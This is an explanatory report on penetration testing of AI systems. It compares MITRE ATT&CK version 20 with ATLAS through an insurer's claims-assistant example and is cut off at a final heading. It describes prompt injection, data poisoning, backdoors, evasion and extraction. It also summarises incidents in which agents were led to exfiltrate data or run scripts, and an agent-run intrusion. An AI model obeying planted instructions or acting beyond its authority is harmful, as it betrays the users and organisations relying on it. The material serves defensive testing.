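# AI-specific attack techniques in penetration tests: what general frameworks miss and how to use MITRE ATLAS

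## Penetration tests, technique catalogues and the ways AI systems are attacked

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system, followed by a report of what the testers tried and what succeeded. Organisations have commissioned such tests for decades, mostly against networks, web applications and the people who use them. Many now also run systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as a language model that answers customers or a classifier that sorts images. Attackers can reach these systems through stolen passwords and unpatched servers, as with any software, but also through the text, pictures and training data that a model takes in. A penetration test may miss that second route, because testers often plan from a general list of techniques that attackers use against ordinary IT systems.

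### What a penetration test is for

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the standard guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, the testers and the system's owner agree on rules and goals and management signs off, but testing has not yet begun. During discovery, the testers collect host names, running services, software versions and staff contacts, and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities and their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they found. A successful attack often gives only partial access, so the testers return to discovery from their new position to look for the next step. The fourth phase is reporting. In most tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses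 that together give more access than any single one would.

The first reader of the report is the owner, who has to fix things. Customers about to hand over data, auditors checking that a control works, and regulators read it for reassurance. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which compares a penetration test to a financial audit. The finance team tracks the money every day, and outsiders then check that the team's process is good enough. On this view, the test samples the organisation's own security work and should not be its main way of finding flaws. Readers who rely on a sample need to know how the testers drew it. The NCSC runs the CHECK scheme for tests that government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure can trust, and its *CHECK Scheme Standard* sets requirements for both the testing and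 the report.

A vulnerability scan is cheaper and mostly automatic. The scanner identifies the operating systems and applications on each machine and checks them against a database of known flaws to find missing patches, old versions and misconfigurations. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners rate each flaw separately, so a list of "low" ratings can give the assessor false confidence when several minor flaws combine into a serious one. AI systems are harder to scan this way, because a scanner can't detect a language model's tendency to obey text in an email by looking up a version number.

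The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the best-known European framework for threat-led red-team exercises at financial firms, including insurers. It contrasts these exercises with penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation. In a TIBER-EU exercise, specialists first gather intelligence on who might attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live production systems, staff and procedures, while its defenders do not know that a test is under way. The exercise has no pass or fail, and firms normally repeat it about every three years.

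A safety evaluation instead tests the model itself, apart from any particular business that uses it. Evaluators send the model a large set of prompts and count how often it produces output it should refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists several such public benchmarks and cautions that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. One benchmark, AgentDojo, is closer to a system test because it measures whether data from outside tools can hijack a model that is carrying out a task. But AgentDojo supplies its own tools, so a good score is little evidence that a forged email couldn't trigger a payment through a company's own software and permissions. Safety evaluations and penetration tests are even easier to confuse because AI developers also call their adversarial testing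 of models "red teaming".

### Methodologies and catalogues

A test methodology describes how to carry out a test, including what to agree beforehand, what order to work in and which skills the testers need. Examples are the NIST guide and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which practitioners wrote. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to software security, has produced several. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes the newest, released in November 2025, which has separate tests for an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data.

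A technique catalogue is a structured list of what attackers do, without instructions for testing. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a general catalogue of techniques seen in attacks on enterprise, mobile and industrial systems, and ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) explains that ATLAS is organised like ATT&CK. Both group techniques by tactic. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. Some techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. In the mid-2025 edition of ATLAS, for example, technique AML.T0024 was extracting information from a model through its query interface, and sub-technique AML.T0024.002 was copying the model that way.

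When testers write "We followed the NIST guide" in a report, readers learn that the process was orderly but not which attacks the testers tried. Two firms could follow the same methodology exactly and cover entirely different attacks. "We tested against ATT&CK" describes the range of attacks the testers had in mind, but not how hard they tried each one.

Testers plan a scenario by choosing techniques from a catalogue that match what a likely attacker would do, such as sending a phishing email, then using a stolen password, then searching shared files. In the report they label each finding with a technique's identifier, so that defenders can look up advice on detection and compare results from year to year. Many reports also include a coverage chart, a grid with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique, in which the testers colour the cells they tried. Readers can easily infer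 too much from these charts. A coloured cell doesn't show whether the testers tried a technique once or spent a week on it, and a technique missing from the catalogue has no cell, so the chart doesn't show that it went untested.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI system is an ordinary information system that contains a model. Its infrastructure consists of servers, networks, cloud accounts and access keys. Its application code receives a request, prepares the model's input and processes the output. The model may run on the company's own machines or, as with most large language models, on a provider's.

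A model receives data through training, before it is used, and through retrieval, when the application searches a store of documents during use and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. These two kinds of data are not always separate. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume in their reference architecture that companies keep retraining models on data from daily operation, so something a stranger submits can later become training data.

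Some systems also include an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds the results back into the next call. Its tools are the functions it can use, such as sending an email or running a search. Its memory is whatever it stores from one session to the next.

These attacks exploit the same weakness, which is that a language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results as a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can now stop SQL injection by passing the data separately from the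 command. For language models, they found no defence that gave full protection, and they advise designers to assume that an attacker's text will sometimes get through.

### The main classes of attack

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. A visitor to a car dealer's website might get the chatbot to offer a car for almost nothing. Cruder versions tell the model to ignore its instructions. Subtler ones use role-play, an encoding such as base64, or a translation into a less common language, so that the model still understands the request but its safety training does not cover the form. The attacker may want to obtain forbidden output, misuse a tool, or extract the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that, with some models, a small set of fixed questions was enough to extract more than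 60% of the system prompts.

Indirect prompt injection requires no contact with the model. The attacker plants instructions in a document, email or web page and waits for the model to read them for someone else, who is usually the victim. Researchers have shown how an email could make a mail assistant forward private messages to an attacker's inbox, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's address book, like a computer worm. The planted text can be in a part of the document that people never see.

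Evasion attacks mostly target classifiers. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. In the textbook example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Researchers have also made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. An attacker can calculate the alteration from the model's parameters or, without access to them, send in many variants and watch how the answers change.

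Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from or looks things up in. An attacker who gets altered images into a training set can lower the model's overall accuracy or plant a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Documents that a model looks up are an easier target because the model doesn't have to be retrained, and in research, one planted document was enough to steer a model's answers. This kind of poisoning can overlap with indirect prompt injection, because the same document can contain both false facts, which poison the data, and commands, which are an injection.

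Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. The substitute needs to match the original's behaviour, but not its parameters. The theft itself may matter less than the evasion attacks it makes possible, because the attacker can prepare them on the copy with unlimited attempts and no monitoring. Kiribuchi and colleagues mention a simple precaution of returning only the classification, without the confidence score.

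Models can also reveal their training data. Language models memorise some passages word for word, and an attacker who supplies the words that came before a private detail can sometimes get the model to continue with that detail. This works better the more the attacker already knows. Membership inference, a weaker attack, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but that can still be harmful if the set contains only people who defaulted on loans.

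Kiribuchi and colleagues count eleven types of attack in all, including malicious code inside a downloaded model file and inputs designed to waste computing power.

### The insurer's claims assistant

An insurer might let an AI system handle its smaller claims. A customer emails a description of the damage and some photographs. The insurer's application passes the photographs to an image classifier, which the insurer itself trained on past claims to flag pictures that look fraudulent. The application then builds a prompt from the system prompt, the email, the relevant passages of the policy documents, notes on the case so far and the classifier's output. It sends the prompt to a language model run by an outside provider. The model can draft a reply or request a tool that searches the policy documents, looks up the customer's record or pays a claim of up to €500 without human approval. Larger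 claims and those with flagged photographs go to the claims staff, who can also type questions to the AI system.

This system has at least five trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between parties or components that should not fully trust each other.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Public to inbox | Emails, attachments, damage photographs | Anyone with an email address |
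| Document store to prompt | Policy wording, internal guidance | Anyone able to edit or upload a document |
| Insurer to model provider | Customer data going out, replies and tool requests coming back | A dishonest insider at the provider, or a thief with the insurer's access key |
| Model output to tools | Requests to look up a record, send a reply or pay a claim | Anyone whose text has swayed the model |
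| Past claims to classifier training | Photographs and the labels that staff gave them | A claimant who submits doctored photographs over a long period, or a dishonest employee |

The insurer's main fear is a wrongful payment. An email with planted instructions or a false entry in the case notes could cause the model to request one. A thief with a staff password might obtain one without using the model, which is one reason OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends combining AI tests with conventional ones.

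The next fear is a leak of customer data. An injected email that asks for another customer's details is a more direct route to this data than recovering training data, because the provider trained the language model without the insurer's files. Customer records reach the model through prompts and lookups. This judgement would change if the insurer later trained a language model on its own claims correspondence.

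The third outcome is that the classifier accepts a fraudulent photograph. Evasion can cause this directly, and poisoning can make it possible months ahead. Extraction is harder because claimants never see the classifier's output, but they do get a slow and expensive signal from whether the insurer paid at once or referred the claim to a person.

### What would count as evidence of resistance

Suppose the insurer's board receives a penetration-test report with no serious findings and an ATT&CK coverage chart that is mostly filled in. Does the report show that the claims assistant and the fraud classifier resist attack? If not, what should the insurer have asked for?

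Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers can sometimes give, so confidence in a defence has to come from testing. Evidence of resistance therefore means only that competent testers tried named techniques against a stated version of the system, by routes open to a real attacker, and that the attempts either failed or succeeded at a known rate.

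For the wrongful payment, the testers would send emails with planted instructions through the real inbox, with the insurer's filters switched on. They would decide beforehand what counts as success and repeat each attempt, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the criterion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that such a rate means little unless the attacks fit the business, so a stock list of chatbot insults would be unsuitable here. The testers would also bypass the model and send forged requests straight to the payment service, as OWASP advises for any tool an agent can use. If that service checks the payee, the amount and the claim independently, the insurer may lose nothing even when the model is fooled. If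 it relies on the model, even a low success rate is a problem, because an attacker can send thousands of emails for free.

To test for the leak, testers with one customer's access would try to obtain another's records, both through the assistant and by querying the document index and customer database directly. To test the photograph check, they would submit doctored images and count how many pass. The classifier misses some fraudulent photographs even when nobody has doctored them, so testers would have to subtract those misses to measure the attack's effect.

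## What ATT&CK covers of attacks on AI systems

The insurer's board can learn about an attack on the claims assistant from an ATT&CK coverage chart only if ATT&CK lists that attack. ATT&CK listed no attacks on AI systems before October 2026. MITRE has since added a few, but nearly all of them concern language models, so they are of almost no use for testing the insurer's image classifier.

### How a technique gets into ATT&CK

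ATT&CK grew out of a MITRE research project on detecting intruders. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how one team imitated known attackers inside a monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to spot them. The teams needed a shared list of what intruders do, so MITRE wrote one for Windows networks in 2013. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE later extended it to Mac and Linux computers, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems.

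Below sub-techniques, ATT&CK lists procedures, the particular ways attackers have carried out a technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to steal passwords from a computer's memory. Each technique's page includes procedures from real attacks as evidence that the technique has been used.

MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if real attackers have used it. Its *Contribute* page, for outsiders who want to propose an entry, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have done. Proposers must send references that show a real adversary using the technique, and MITRE gives priority to common behaviour with clear public documentation. A penetration tester who invents a new attack on the claims assistant and proves that it works could not get it into ATT&CK on that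 evidence. According to the FAQ, MITRE also draws on published research that stays close to what attackers already do, because attackers often pick up new techniques quickly. Together, the two pages suggest that MITRE may use research to help describe a technique but won't add one on the basis of research alone.

This rule saves testers time, because someone with two weeks to test a network can assume that every technique in ATT&CK has worked for a real attacker and need not spend days on unproven ones. But it has also delayed coverage of attacks on AI. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023, within months of the first chatbots that could read web pages, and MITRE added it to ATT&CK more than three years later.

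MITRE had few public incidents to draw on in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the third edition of OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the list based on recorded incidents alone. According to OWASP, security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach a public database. That may be right, but recorded incidents would also be rare if criminals had so far found little need for prompt injection.

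Some attacks on AI systems are also hard to detect. When an insurer pays a claim because a doctored photograph fooled its classifier, its records show an ordinary paid claim. Someone who copies a model by querying it looks like a heavy user. A catalogue that depends on incident reports will be slow to include attacks that victims don't notice, even common ones.

ATT&CK is also limited in scope. Strom and colleagues describe it as a model of how outsiders break into computer networks and operate inside them. It does not list every way to attack software, and they refer readers to CAPEC and CWE, two other MITRE catalogues, for that. A claimant who emails a doctored photograph does not break into the insurer's network or operate inside it.

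### What version 20 added

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. The enterprise part, which is the one relevant to the insurer, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE lists new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main changes. AI-focused techniques attack AI systems, and AI-enabled techniques use AI to attack something else.

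Two of the additions are plainly AI-focused. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid for security exams, shows Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) as new entries under Execution, the tactic of running the attacker's code on a victim's system. The placement makes sense because a language model that follows instructions in planted text serves the attacker much as a computer does when it runs a malicious script. The indirect kind also has an older counterpart in ATLAS, AML.T0051.001, which MITRE's *Indirect* defines in terms similar to those used here.

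A third addition is exfiltration through AI agents, which means using an agent to get stolen data out of the victim's systems. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, lists it among the new techniques, along with prompt injection and the theft of app-specific passwords. An agent can exfiltrate data with its normal tools. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on similar entries in ATLAS, gives the example of an attacker whose prompt makes an agent send sensitive data in an email. The message may look like the agent's usual work to a monitoring system.

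The totals show that version 20 has no other new entries for attacks on AI, such as evasion, poisoning or model extraction. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19, released on 28 April, lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, so version 20 added five techniques and four sub-techniques. Rees marks three techniques and four sub-techniques as new in the columns from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment. That leaves two new techniques for the other columns, where the two that 三村 names, exfiltration through agents and password theft, would belong.

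ATT&CK had no named technique for attacking AI systems from its first public release in 2015 through version 19, which stayed current until October 2026. Version 18, released in October 2025, mostly changed the advice to defenders, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported. Version 19 came closer with a new entry on text hidden in invisible characters, which mentions in passing that attackers may conceal prompt injections in emails or documents this way. But that entry describes how to hide text, so a tester who used it to label a prompt injection would have recorded how the injection was hidden but not the injection itself.

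A penetration-test report should state which version of ATT&CK the testers used. A plan drawn up from version 19 in the summer of 2026 had no cell for prompt injection, which MITRE added in version 20. Identifiers also change between versions. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in version 19 and moved much of its content to new numbers, so Impair Defenses (T1562), which was in version 18, is no longer in the current matrix. Testers should copy names and definitions from MITRE's technique pages for the version they cite.

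Some older names in the matrix sound related to AI but aren't. Input Injection (T1674) covers simulated keystrokes, such as those from a malicious USB device. Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) covers attacks on the automated systems that build software, not poisoned training data. The old tactic name Defense Evasion referred to hiding from security tools, not to evasion attacks on classifiers.

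### Attackers who use AI

Before version 20, most of the AI-related text in ATT&CK was about attackers using AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* reproduces two such entries from version 19. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers an attacker who asks a chatbot which people to target at a company or what technology the company uses. Generate Content (T1683) covers made-up text, images, audio and video, such as a phishing email in the victim's language or a cloned voice. An older entry, Artificial Intelligence, covers obtaining AI tools. A company with no AI systems could be the victim of any of these.

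The largest public attempt to fit such attackers into ATT&CK comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. They recorded 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. The accounts most often used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

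All 13,873 actions matched something in ATT&CK, but the matches did not show which attackers were most dangerous. The clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The median account used 16. The campaign stood out because an AI agent ran most of the intrusion, choosing the next step and carrying it out with little human help. ATT&CK had no identifier for this, and Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for autonomous behaviour that links many techniques.

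Two features of the study weaken its numbers. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, so a complete match was likely from the start. The risk score also counts how much the model contributed to the harm, so an attacker whose AI did most of the work would score high almost by definition. The missing identifier, however, is documented and doesn't depend on the score.

Guru and colleagues found ATT&CK incomplete as a description of who is attacking and how autonomously, whereas the insurer needs to know whether it fully describes what can happen to a language model and a classifier. A conventional test against ATT&CK would still be good preparation if an AI agent broke into the insurer's network with a stolen password, because the agent would be doing familiar things faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away,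 Google Warns*, Google's threat researchers found that attackers in recent AI-run intrusions still rely on compromised credentials and unpatched systems, and that the new difficulty is speed and scale.

Version 20 also adds a campaign, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes what appears to be part of the same campaign. The hackers used an AI system to write exploitation tools and guide the attack. They stole data from government IT systems but did not get into the equipment that controls the water supply. All the systems they attacked were conventional, so a test plan modelled on this campaign would not include attempts to fool the claims assistant. An attacker could make such an attempt without using AI, for example by writing an email by hand.

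### The attack classes compared with version 20

The table shows how far version 20 of ATT&CK covers the main ways of attacking AI systems. "General" means ATT&CK has an entry for an ordinary step, such as using a stolen password, that would let an attacker do the same damage.

| Attack class | Position in version 20 | Relevant entries | What has no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Named | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | |
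| Indirect prompt injection | Named | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | |
| Data theft through an agent's tools | Named, as 三村 reports | Exfiltration through AI agents | Other misuse of tools, such as payments |
| Evasion of a classifier | Absent | None | Altering an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Training-data poisoning | General | Valid Accounts (T1078), Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), Data Manipulation (T1565) | Poisoned examples sent in through normal channels |
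| Model extraction | Absent; general for theft of the model file | Valid Accounts, Data from Local System (T1005) | Copying a model by querying it |
| Recovery of training data | Absent; general for theft of the data files | Valid Accounts, Data from Local System | Getting the model to reveal what it learned |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | Partly named, partly general | Indirect Prompt Injection, Valid Accounts, Data Manipulation | False facts in a document that anyone may submit |
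| Poisoning of agent memory | Partly named | Indirect Prompt Injection | Planted text that stays in memory and affects later sessions |
| Malicious code in a model file | General | Supply Chain Compromise | |
| Inputs that waste computing power | General | Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499) | |

ATT&CK's general entries cover attacks that begin with a break-in. Valid Accounts is the use of a real user's login, and Data Manipulation is changing stored data to influence a business process or a decision. These two entries describe fairly well an attack in which a thief logs in with an insurance claims handler's password and relabels a thousand fraudulent photographs as genuine before the next training run. A tester who tried the login and checked who can edit the labels would have tested a real route to poisoning the training data. The entries don't describe an attack in which a claimant submits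 doctored photographs over many months and the insurer itself adds them to the training set, because the claimant has stolen no password and changed no stored data.

Supply chain compromise, which means tampering with a product before it reaches the victim, has a similar limit. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a July 2025 update to the code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The update contained a prompt that instructed the assistant to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. A tester using ATT&CK version 18 could have filed the tampered update as a supply chain compromise, but would have had no entry for the prompt inside it.

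The entries for retrieval stores and memory are the hardest to judge. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a demonstration in which a malicious email entered an assistant's retrieval database and the assistant then produced further emails containing the same prompt. Indirect Prompt Injection covers the model reading and following the planted text. It doesn't cover the text staying in the database, possibly for weeks, where it could affect another user's session. ATT&CK's Persistence tactic covers staying in a system, but none of the 22 techniques that Rees lists under it in version 20 is about an AI system's memory. Testers might reasonably interpret T1698 to include planted text that stays in the database, but not false facts, because a document that misstates the policy terms gives the model no instructions.

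ATT&CK has no general entry for evasion, or fooling a classifier, but it partly covers evasion of security tools. Some antivirus products use machine learning to recognise malware, and attackers disguise their files to get past them. ATT&CK lists that disguise under Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027). It doesn't cover evasion of other classifiers, such as one that sorts photographs for a claims department.

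ATT&CK may lack an entry for model extraction more because of its scope than because of a lack of evidence. MITRE evidently knew of the problem, since its text for Query Public AI Services cites a February 2026 Google threat report with "Distillation" in its title. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, and doing this without permission is a form of model extraction. But ATT&CK was built to describe break-ins to networks, and a person who copies a model through a paid account doesn't need to break into the provider's network.

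### The three outcomes the insurer fears

Version 20 covers leaks of customer data better than it covers any other outcome. The most likely leak starts with an email whose planted instructions make the claims assistant look up another customer's record and put it in a reply. Indirect Prompt Injection covers the first half of this attack, and the new technique that 三村 reports covers the second half. In GeminiJack, another case that Help Net Security recounts, the attack followed the same pattern: instructions in shared documents and calendar entries made Google's enterprise assistant send company data to an outside server. The attack routes that have no entry matter less here, because an outsider has little chance of recovering customer data from either model's training.

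ATT&CK covers the start of a wrongful-payment attack well, but its coverage of the later steps is patchy. It has entries for an emailed instruction to pay (Indirect Prompt Injection), a stolen staff password (Valid Accounts) and the result (Financial Theft). At least two routes fall outside these entries. In one, a claimant's first email contains no instruction but falsely says that an adjuster has already inspected the car and accepted the estimate. The application saves this in the case notes, and a week later the model reads it as the insurer's own record and requests the payment. In the other, a photograph that fools the classifier can lead directly to a payment on a small claim.

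The outcome ATT&CK covers least is a fraudulent photograph getting past the classifier. A sub-technique of Generate Content covers creating or manipulating images for purposes that include financial theft, and ATT&CK also covers a dishonest employee or password thief altering the training labels. It has no technique for adding a faint pattern that makes the classifier pass a picture it would otherwise flag, submitting doctored claims that gradually corrupt the training data, or practising on a substitute model. A fraudster needs only an email address and patience to do any of these. Testers could therefore try every technique in version 20 that applies to the insurer without sending the classifier an image designed to fool it.

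## What ATLAS and other AI-specific catalogues cover

ATLAS has entries for the attacks on the fraud classifier that ATT&CK omits. MITRE accepts techniques into ATLAS on weaker evidence than it requires for ATT&CK, so a tester who plans from ATLAS has to check how much evidence supports each entry and how much the entry leaves unspecified.

### How ATLAS is built

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020 as a table of attacks on AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE partners with Microsoft to address generative AI security risks* (2023). MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, gives a creation date for every entry. The entries on evasion, poisoning and model extraction date back to May 2021. MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS in October 2023, three years before adding it to ATT&CK.

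The July 2026 matrix has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Impact. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers every way of gaining access to a model, from holding a full copy of its parameters to entering the physical place where its data is collected. A claimant who emails a photograph to the insurer already has limited access of this kind. AI Attack Staging covers preparation for an attack, such as training a substitute model or computing an altered image.

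ATLAS assigns ID numbers to its techniques, mitigations (defensive measures, such as AML.M0024), and case studies (such as AML.CS0042). It also labels each technique with the types of system it applies to: Predictive AI (which includes classifiers), Generative AI, Agentic AI, and Enterprise (ordinary IT).

The Enterprise label is there because ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK. Of the 94 techniques numbered up to AML.T0108, 27 link to an ATT&CK technique, among them Valid Accounts and Phishing. MITRE rewrote the definitions to suit AI systems, so Valid Accounts includes stolen keys to a model provider's service. But ATT&CK has 227 enterprise techniques, so a test of the insurer's network based on ATLAS alone would have limited coverage.

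ATLAS also contains AI-enabled techniques, such as Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) and Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102). AI Service API (AML.T0096) came from the SesameOp case, in which, according to Zenity, attackers hid their commands to a backdoor in traffic to an OpenAI service. A tester who reports covering forty ATLAS techniques may therefore have spent part of that effort on attacks that don't involve the claims assistant.

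A case study breaks one attack into steps and labels each step with a technique. Some cases are real incidents and others are exercises by researchers. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) cites an incident in which attackers fooled a face-recognition system at a foreign tax authority and caused more than $77 million in losses. Of the public cases mentioned here, this is closest to the insurer's problem with doctored photographs, because the attackers made money by getting false images past a classifier.

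The nearest case to the wrongful payment is an exercise on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes how an outsider with no account at the company got false content into the data that Copilot searches. When an employee asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account number and cited a genuine-looking file as its source. In the scenario, the employee then sends the money. Zenity's collaboration with MITRE added eight techniques to ATLAS, including RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.

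### One entry in full: LLM Prompt Injection

MITRE files LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) under the Execution tactic, as PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS shows. ATT&CK's own prompt-injection entries are now under the same tactic. In the July data file, MITRE treats an injection as a possible first foothold from which an attacker continues to other steps. The entry covers generative and agentic systems, so it does not apply to the insurer's image classifier.

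There are three sub-techniques, the familiar direct and indirect kinds and a newer one:

- Direct (AML.T0051.000): at the insurer, this would take a dishonest member of the claims staff or a thief with a staff login.
- Indirect (AML.T0051.001): emails to the claims inbox belong here.
- Triggered (AML.T0051.002): a user's action or an event in the victim's systems sets off a prompt that may have been lying there for some time. An attacker might plant text in a document that the assistant opens only when a claim reaches a certain stage.

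The last two overlap. An emailed instruction that the assistant reads on arrival is indirect, but MITRE also gives this kind of event, an incoming email, as an example of an agent's trigger. Testers could defend either label, and they should state in the report which they chose and why.

The entry covers only the moment when the model takes in the text and follows it. MITRE has separate techniques for what happens before and after. To attack the claims assistant, a tester might refine the prompt's wording (LLM Prompt Crafting, AML.T0065), hide it in white text or image metadata (LLM Prompt Obfuscation, AML.T0068), and get it into the inbox (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, AML.T0093). After the injection, the model would request the payment (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053), resulting in Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000). If the insurer blocked payments while the model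 was handling an outsider's email, the tester could plant an instruction to wait for the next request (Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, AML.T0094).

If testers report a successful attack only as "AML.T0051", the insurer's developers have to guess at which of these steps a fix would have stopped the attack.

ATLAS links the entry to several case studies and demonstrations. Help Net Security summarises some from 2023. In one, researchers found that a malicious website, read through a ChatGPT plug-in, could take over a chat session and send its history to an attacker. In another, a user of MathGPT, a website that answered mathematics questions with GPT-3, could type a prompt that gave access to the site's secret key for OpenAI's service. In a February 2026 exercise, according to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page and got the AI agent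 OpenClaw to run a malicious script without telling its user.

The advice on defence is less developed. One mitigation, AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), is to record what goes into and comes out of the model. Logs may help the insurer find an injection later, but they don't stop a payment. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods, has a page for *LLM Prompt Injection*, but the page contained only a definition when MITRE last revised it. ATT&CK's defensive advice is far more developed, with 703 detection strategies in the enterprise part of version 20, by MITRE's count.

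### The maturity labels

Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS includes techniques that real attackers have not yet used, and it labels each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE introduced this label, called maturity, in September 2025 with three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident against such a system. MITRE has since added a maturity filter to the ATLAS website (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

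Of the 94 techniques up to AML.T0108 in the July 2026 file, 42 are Realized, 47 Demonstrated and 5 Feasible, so more than half would fail ATT&CK's rule. Testing only the Realized techniques to save time would be a mistake for several reasons.

First, a technique can have a higher label than the sub-technique that matters. LLM Prompt Injection and its Direct sub-technique are labelled Realized, but the Indirect sub-technique, which should worry the insurer most, was labelled only Demonstrated in July 2026. Keeping only Realized sub-techniques would have removed the emailed instruction from the test plan.

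The label was also probably out of date. Three months later, ATT&CK version 20, which requires evidence of use by real attackers, added indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. It also cites a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These findings show that people are attempting attacks, but not whether the attacks succeed.

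Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is a clearer case of a label that is too low. MITRE rates it Feasible, the level for research results, but its entry lists several reported frauds, including one that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Two other entries describe nearly the same act but have different labels. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is Feasible, while discovering the system prompt, under Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069.002), is Demonstrated. The labels are best read as the minimum level each technique has reached.

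They are still useful for the photograph test. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) has sub-techniques for different ways of altering an input. Computing the alteration from the model's parameters, finding it through repeated queries, and preparing it on a substitute model are all rated Demonstrated. Manual Modification, which means editing by hand through trial and error, is rated Realized. Researchers have mostly studied computed patterns, but the evidence from incidents points to crude edits, so the insurer's testers should try ordinary photo-editing software before computed alterations.

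### Growth, and why the counts conflict

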